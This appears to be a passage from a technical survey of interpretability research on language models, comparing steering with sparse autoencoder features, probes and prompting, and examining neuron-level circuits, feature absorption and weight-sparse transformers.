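*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested several steering methods on the same concepts. The early experiments could not be compared directly because they used different tasks and measures. *AxBench* used 500 concept descriptions for each of four layers, two in a smaller Gemma 2 model and two in a larger one, drawn from automatically generated labels for SAE features. A language model gave every steered response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent.

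The overall score for a response is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

A response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. If any score is zero, the response gets zero, so a method can't succeed by inserting the concept into nonsense. The translation *Gran útil*, which was singular but meaningless, would have failed this test.

Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detected the concept in text. Their detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the four layers.

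| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

In the prompting condition, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. LoRA is an efficient form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights.

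The lowest overall score above zero is 1, which requires a 1 on all three questions. An average of 0.165 therefore means that between 8 and 16.5 percent of the responses steered with labelled SAE features passed all three. The range is 12 to 24 percent for the difference of means and 45 to 89 percent for prompting. A reader who saw only a few successful responses from either steering method would greatly overestimate how often it works.

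ReFT-r1 also steers by adding a multiple of one vector, but it trains that vector on examples of the desired output as well as on detection. It scored more than twice as high as the difference of means. Adding one direction is therefore not inherently as weak as the two lower scores suggest, and much of the difficulty is in finding a good direction.

The linear probe makes the same point from the other side. It was one of the best detectors and steered worse than the SAE features. Two neurons are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose neuron 1 carries sentiment plus some unrelated quantity u, and neuron 2 carries only u:

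h₁ = s + u, h₂ = u.

Suppose one neuron's activation is h₁ = s + u, where s is sentiment and u is unrelated to it, and a second neuron's is h₂ = u. A probe can recover sentiment perfectly by computing h₁ − h₂, so its direction is proportional to (1, −1). Steering toward positive sentiment along that direction also lowers neuron 2, which carries no sentiment. If u is balanced across positive and negative texts, the difference of means gives the direction (1, 0) instead, and steering along it changes only sentiment. For a similar reason, Jørgensen and Hansen represent an SAE's features by its decoder directions rather than its encoder directions.

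To help the SAEs, Wu and colleagues tried picking the dictionary feature that best separated 144 labelled examples of each concept. If all of the roughly 16,000 features had been useless, the best would have scored about 0.69 on those examples by chance. The chosen features averaged 0.917 on new, harder examples, so luck does not explain their success at detection. Yet they steered no better than the features with the original labels. Antverg and Belinkov had found the same mismatch in BERT, where the neurons that predicted best were often not the best ones to change.

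The comparison is not entirely fair to SAEs. Difference of means and ReFT-r1 learned from examples of the exact concept the judge would look for, while the SAE relied on a label that might be wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels lean towards single words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the low scores. But every concept on the list came from an SAE feature's label, which should have favoured the SAEs.

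### Choosing the right features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied within months, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), that the problem was the choice of features. They gave each feature two scores, both based on the tokens that the feature's direction would most directly make more likely. The input score is high if the feature is active on text containing those tokens. The output score is high if strengthening the feature makes the model produce them.

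A feature can have a high input score without a high output score, or the reverse. For example, a feature that is active whenever a text mentions baseball might help the model recognise the subject without making it write about baseball. Arad and colleagues found that features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. The usual way of labelling a feature, by looking at the texts that activate it most, is therefore a poor guide to how well it will steer. The early neuron studies ran the same risk when they ranked neurons by how well they predicted a concept.

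Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with subject tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their questions on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They measured how well each feature's activity on the posts matched each tag. They dropped rare tags and features with low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag. The dictionaries had about 131,000 features.

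On several forums, these features steered Gemma about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but they still fell short of prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

They tried 20 strengths for each feature, chose one using some instructions and scored it on others, which avoids the winner's curse at that step. They also tuned the pipeline on one layer and seven forums, then tested it on another layer and four other forums.

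Part of the improvement came from easier concepts. Prompting also did better with the new labels than with the old ones, probably because a label like "baseball" is simpler to act on than a typical automatic label. But the gap between feature steering and prompting on the concept score nearly closed, which easier labels alone would not explain.

Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 randomly drawn features in the same way, keeping their automatic labels. This control group is especially useful because the LSTM studies had nothing like it. The random features gave results about as poor as those in AxBench. Even under their original automatic labels, the selected features steered better than the random ones, so better labels were not the only reason for the improvement.

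The good results therefore describe a small, carefully chosen part of the dictionary. Fifty matches involve at most 50 of 131,000 features, or about 0.04 percent. They are enough for an experimenter who wants to steer towards one of those 50 subjects, but they are weak evidence that a typical feature gives control over a concept, just as the sentiment neuron was weak evidence about the other 4,095 neurons.

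Researchers still disagree about how best to choose features. Jørgensen and Hansen found that filtering by output score brought only a modest gain once they had matched features to tags, so the score may matter less than Arad's team suggests. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores was suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods. Features whose directions lay close to a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, and the paper recommends including them too.

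Its explanation is feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features. Keeping only the top-ranked features can therefore leave out others that would work just as well. The L1-penalised classifier for hallucination neurons had the same weakness, since it left out neurons closely related to most of those it selected.

### A feature can be silent when its concept is present

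The sparsity penalty can also make a feature fail to activate on some inputs that contain its concept. Korznikov and colleagues list this problem, called feature absorption, among the known failures of SAEs and credit Chanin and colleagues with describing it.

Suppose a model represents praise along a direction a, and the word "delicious" along a perpendicular direction b. Most words of praise produce the activation a. "Delicious" is also a word of praise, so it produces a + b.

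An SAE could learn a and b as two features. It would need both for "delicious", each with activation 1, for a total sparsity penalty of 2λ. It could also keep a as the praise feature and learn (a + b)/√2 as the second, which can represent "delicious" by itself with an activation of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct every word exactly, so training favors the one with the lower penalty. The encoder can keep the praise feature inactive on "delicious" by reading it along a − b, which gives 1 for ordinary praise and 0 for "delicious".

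The praise feature now does not activate on a word of praise. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate it would miss this, because they would all contain praise. They would have to search for praise that doesn't activate the feature.

In this example, absorption harms removal more than addition. Adding the praise feature still moves the activation vector along a. But clamping the feature to zero has no effect on "delicious", because the feature was already at zero on that word, and the praise stays in the vector. A researcher might conclude that the model stores praise somewhere outside the direction a, when the dictionary has only split the concept awkwardly across features.

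### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests could tell a good dictionary from a bad one. They built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, using the correct number of features and sparsity.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE accounted for about 67 percent of the variance in the activations. But one of these three found only 3 of the 3,200 true features, counting a cosine above 0.8 as a match. The fourth kind, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for each input, recovered 99.9 percent of the true features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most frequent features.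 So an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong directions, and a rare concept may have no feature at all.

For real models, whose true features are unknown, the team compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions. One kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another kept its encoder fixed. The third, the soft-frozen version, could adjust its decoder directions only as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

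| Test | Versions with random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one attribute without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The test in the last row is the closest to steering, and the partly random dictionaries did as well on it as the trained ones. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that training has found the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests are not enough to validate a dictionary. The same limit applies to favourable results for SAEs generally, including the high interpretability scores that first made features attractive.

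A soft-frozen direction can get much closer to a concept than a purely random one typically does. In 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 purely random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.09 with any given concept. A soft-frozen direction can keep its cosine of 0.8 with a random vector and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that vector. Korznikov and colleagues report that the soft-frozen dictionaries matched fully trained ones on interpretability, but the soft-frozen dictionaries could still have learned a good deal about the model. The result suggests that a feature can pass an interpretability test while pointing only roughly in a concept's direction.

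## Are neurons a better basis than the field came to believe?

Neurons are better units for tracing a language model's computations than many researchers had assumed, as long as "neuron" means a value inside one of the model's feed-forward blocks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 such neurons accounted for nearly all of the measured effect, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better. Some of these neurons still appear to have more than one meaning.

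### Activations and outputs

A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward blocks (MLPs), which process each position in the text separately. In Llama, a block takes a vector x and computes

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

m = W_down h.

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU that acts on each coordinate separately, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, as in an LSTM's gates. The vector h holds the MLP activations, 14,336 per layer in this model. The vector m is the MLP output, 4,096 numbers that the block adds to the residual stream.

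Researchers have used "neuron" for the coordinates of both h and m, but only h has a privileged basis by design. Suppose one coordinate of h tracks plural subjects. W_down multiplies it by a column of 4,096 weights, so it changes every coordinate of m a little. If those weights are equal in size, any 1,000 coordinates of m carry only about 24 percent of the neuron's contribution, whereas a single coordinate of h carries all of it.

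Arora and colleagues suggest that this is why activations work better than outputs. They point out that earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders used MLP outputs to represent neurons, which put neurons at a disadvantage.

Some of the older evidence against neurons, such as the BERT neuron with three apparent meanings, also came from coordinates other than MLP activations. But Foote's GPT-2 neuron with a common and a rare behaviour was an MLP activation, so using MLP activations doesn't remove every neuron with several meanings.

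### Measuring a circuit

A circuit is a part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. Here it is a set of units, and the behaviour is choosing between forms such as "has" and "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". The team measured this choice by d, the logit of the correct form minus the logit of the wrong one.

To test a circuit, they left its units alone and fixed all other units of the same kind at their average activations. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit's units and leaving the others alone. This gives two scores:

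faithfulness = (d_circuit − d_none) / (d_full − d_none)

completeness = (d_rest − d_none) / (d_full − d_none).

Here d_full comes from the intact model, d_none from a model with all these units fixed, d_circuit from one with only the circuit's units active, and d_rest from one with only the other units active. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better.

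For example, suppose d is 5 in the intact model and 1 with all the units fixed. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. If the units outside the circuit give 1.4, its completeness is 0.4/4, or 0.1.

In the neuron experiments, the attention layers keep running, so a faithful circuit of neurons is only part of the mechanism. Attention still has to carry information from the subject to where the model predicts the verb.

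### Estimating each neuron's effect with RelP

Building a circuit requires estimating how much each unit matters. The most direct method, activation patching, replaces one unit's activation with its value from a contrasting sentence, such as "The secretary near the cars", and runs the model again. Patching hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time takes far too many runs.

A cheaper method multiplies the change in a unit's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which d changes with that activation:

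effect ≈ Δhᵢ × ∂d/∂hᵢ.

The gradient method works well only if the slope stays roughly constant. It can fail for SiLU, which computes z × σ(z) with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At z = −1.28, SiLU reaches its lowest value, about −0.28, and its slope is zero. The method therefore estimates that moving z from 0 to −1.28 has no effect, although the output changes from 0 to about −0.28.

Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. Relevance patching (RelP) instead treats σ(z) as a constant. At z = −1.28, σ(z) is about 0.22, and 0.22 × (−1.28) gives the correct change of −0.28. RelP also treats the attention weights and the normalisation scaling factors as constants.

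Products of two changing quantities need another correction. The product (2x)(3x) is 6 at x = 1, but its slope there is 12, so multiplying the slope by x gives 12, twice the right answer. RelP therefore halves the gradient at such products. These changes affect only the estimates, and the team tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared estimates from the plain gradient method and from RelP with the effects measured by activation patching, using 100 pairs of prompts about who receives an object. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for the gradient method and 0.956 for RelP.

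RelP's advantage depends on the task and the units. Arora and colleagues, who developed the method at about the same time, also tried it on a benchmark whose units are whole attention heads and MLPs. Its average error score there was 0.08, the same as the best plain gradient method's.

### Two hundred neurons for verb agreement

Marks and colleagues created the agreement benchmark, which contains four types of sentence. For each type, Arora and colleagues ranked the units on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs, so luck in choosing among roughly 459,000 neurons can't explain the results. But the test sentences followed the same templates as those used for ranking, so a circuit that works on them may still miss neurons that matter in ordinary text.

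When units were ranked with integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations (neurons) were about 100 times smaller than comparable circuits of MLP outputs, even though there are 3.5 times as many activations to choose from. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons.

RelP closed that gap, with nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness using about 200 neurons. The number of distinct neurons is probably smaller, because a neuron that appears at two positions in the sentence counts as two. For example, L19/N12056 (neuron 12,056 in layer 19) appears at three positions in the list for sentences like the one about the secretaries.

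The result does not seem to be specific to Llama. In two Gemma 2 models, activations again gave much smaller circuits than outputs, and did about as well as sparse autoencoder features. Using an autoencoder dictionary four times as large made little difference in the smaller Gemma model. All three models have gated MLPs, and Arora and colleagues suspect that this design helps keep circuits small, but they did not compare it with an ungated one.

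A circuit of 200 units is small for a model of Llama's size, but in the LSTM that Lakretz's team studied, switching off one unit could reduce number agreement to chance on hard sentences. Starting from Llama's top 1,000 neurons, the researchers studying that model needed about 100,000 connections to reach just over 80 percent faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

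### A neuron for state capitals

Arora and colleagues also steered a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. They wrote 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to connect Dallas with Texas and Texas with Austin. They steered it by multiplying a neuron's usual activation by a number α, so α = 0 switches the neuron off and α = 2 doubles its activation.

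One neuron, L23/N8079, had a large effect. An automatic description links it to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Varying α between 0 and 2 could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in more than half of the 50 questions.

This resembles the early steering experiments, with some improvements. The activation never exceeded twice its usual value, whereas Anthony Bau's team had to set one tense neuron to −50. The neuron also came from a circuit for the Dallas question, so its effect on other questions is evidence that it does more than help produce the word "Austin". But all 50 questions are about state capitals, so the experiment can't show what else the neuron might do in other texts.

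The team made more choices by hand in the full circuit for the Dallas question. RelP selected 257 neurons, and of these the team picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They sorted the 23 into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They steered each group with its own α, chosen between −4 and 4.

Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer when suppressed. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "state" group left the answer unchanged.

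This is good evidence that some groups of neurons affect particular steps of the reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the 23 neurons explain the answer, because they make up only 9 percent of the circuit and the researchers picked them based on their descriptions. Trying several strengths also gave each group several chances to produce the expected change. A fairer comparison would test random groups from the same 257 neurons at the same range of strengths.

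The team also excluded 12 neurons from its case-study circuits because they were active in every dataset and at many positions. These neurons do little to explain why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", but they can still have large effects. Seven of them appear in the results of another case study, on how the model infers a user's gender, with attribution scores between 3 and 14 percent of the total. Leaving them out makes the explanation easier to read but less complete.

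This hand-picking doesn't affect the agreement benchmark, where neurons were chosen by a numerical score and tested on unseen sentences. The benchmark is therefore the better evidence that circuits of neurons can be small, while the capital experiment shows how much influence a single neuron can have.

### Small circuits can contain neurons with several meanings

A circuit is small if few neurons matter for one task, but those neurons may have other roles that a test of verb agreement cannot detect.

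Several neurons in the agreement circuits seem to have more than one role. L30/N13476 is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural words in other languages. L19/N12056 is negative on plural subjects in English. Its positive activations are less consistent, but they tend to fall on Spanish and Portuguese plural forms of "to be able to".

Both neurons are related to plurals, so a broader description might cover part of their behaviour. But it would have to explain why different kinds of plural produce opposite signs. In that respect, the neurons look a little like the earlier example h = f₁ − f₂, where one number stores two features.

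In another example, the team asked the model for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and measured when each neuron influenced the answer. Neuron L21/N10677 contributed almost only when the sum ended in 1. If we pick at random one sum that ends in 1 and one that doesn't, the neuron contributes more to the first with a probability of 0.999. But its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists.

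The description may be wrong, or the neuron may have both roles. In either case, we couldn't learn everything we wanted to know about the neuron from the description or the arithmetic test alone.

The addition study also checked its search method by looking for neurons that track whether a sum leaves a particular remainder when divided by 3, 7 or 9, a property with no obvious use in decimal addition. The best scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, where 0.5 is chance, so the search does not find a convincing neuron for every proposed property.

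Some properties that seemed more likely to have their own neuron did not have one either. When the model had to give the opposite of a word in nine languages, Arora and colleagues found neurons for particular languages and concepts. But no neuron controlled the output language by itself, and none represented the idea of an opposite in every prompt. So the capital neuron is not typical, even among the neurons in this study.

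### Training a network to use few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make neurons easier to interpret by forcing most of a network's weights to be zero during training. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

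This favors storing concepts along single coordinates. A neuron can read a concept stored along one coordinate with one connection, but it takes ten connections to read all of a concept spread evenly over ten coordinates. When connections are scarce, using a single coordinate leaves more of them for other computations.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model to find the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. They fixed all units outside the circuit at their average activations. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well.

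The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find where the string began and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The copied value determines whether the model closes the string with a single or double mark.

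The task uses 9 of the 41 connections between the main parts of this circuit and the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues checked the circuit's units on the full range of training text and found that only some had exactly one meaning. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also had other functions. So even strong pressure during training did not produce a separate neuron for every concept.

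Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team does not expect the method to produce frontier models.

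They therefore also tried using a sparse model to interpret a dense one. They trained the two to carry out corresponding computations, with learned maps between their activations. They then moved one coordinate of the sparse model from its value for a double quotation mark towards its value for a single one, and used the maps to apply this change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A single coordinate in the sparse model thus corresponded to a direction in the dense one. A similar test with colons at the ends of lines had a smaller effect.

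### Does a pruned circuit show what the network does?

Pruning searches for a small set of units that gives the right answers, but the whole network may rely on a different set. A 2026 replication with models trained on simple stories largely reproduced the smaller circuits, though it also found several signs of this problem.

One test used a deliberately meaningless rule, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The models had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 units that followed it with more than 95 percent accuracy. That was more than the roughly 10 units needed for the sensible choice between "he" and "she", but it shows that finding a small circuit for a task is not enough to establish that the original network used it.

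Pruning also changed the role of some units. One was positive on men's names in the original network but negative on women's names in the pruned one. In another task, pruning used only sentences about two people of different genders. Many of the resulting circuits failed when both people had the same gender, although the original model chose the right pronoun in 81 percent of those cases.

The replication mostly set the removed units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which may produce more faithful circuits. The criticism therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's circuits are wrong, and it concerns the pruning method rather than sparse training itself.

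Pruning a dense model can similarly change the role of the components that remain. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30 percent of GPT-2's MLP neurons, choosing them by the size of their weights. The model then had to name which of two people had received something. All 26 attention heads of a known circuit for this task were still in place, but those that normally promote the correct name now suppressed it, and accuracy was only 17.7 percent.

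High faithfulness and low completeness do not rule out such problems, because the effects of units missing from the circuit can cancel. Suppose neuron A adds 5 to the logit difference, B adds 4 and C subtracts 4, for a total of 5. A circuit containing only A also gives 5, and removing A leaves 0, so A appears to explain everything. But B and C also matter, since removing B alone lowers the total to 1 and removing C alone raises it to 9.

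A pruning method that rewards small circuits favors leaving out both B and C. RelP is less prone to this problem because it scores each neuron separately, and B and C would both rank highly. But Arora and colleagues also tested their circuits by fixing all the other neurons at once, so the scores alone do not rule out cancellation. Fixing random subsets of those neurons would be a stricter test, because it would often fix only one of a pair like B and C.

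Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing units at their averages is not a perfect test. Their best evidence that a circuit reflects the original network comes from a prediction about nested lists. One circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. A longer list should dilute that average and make the model close too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.
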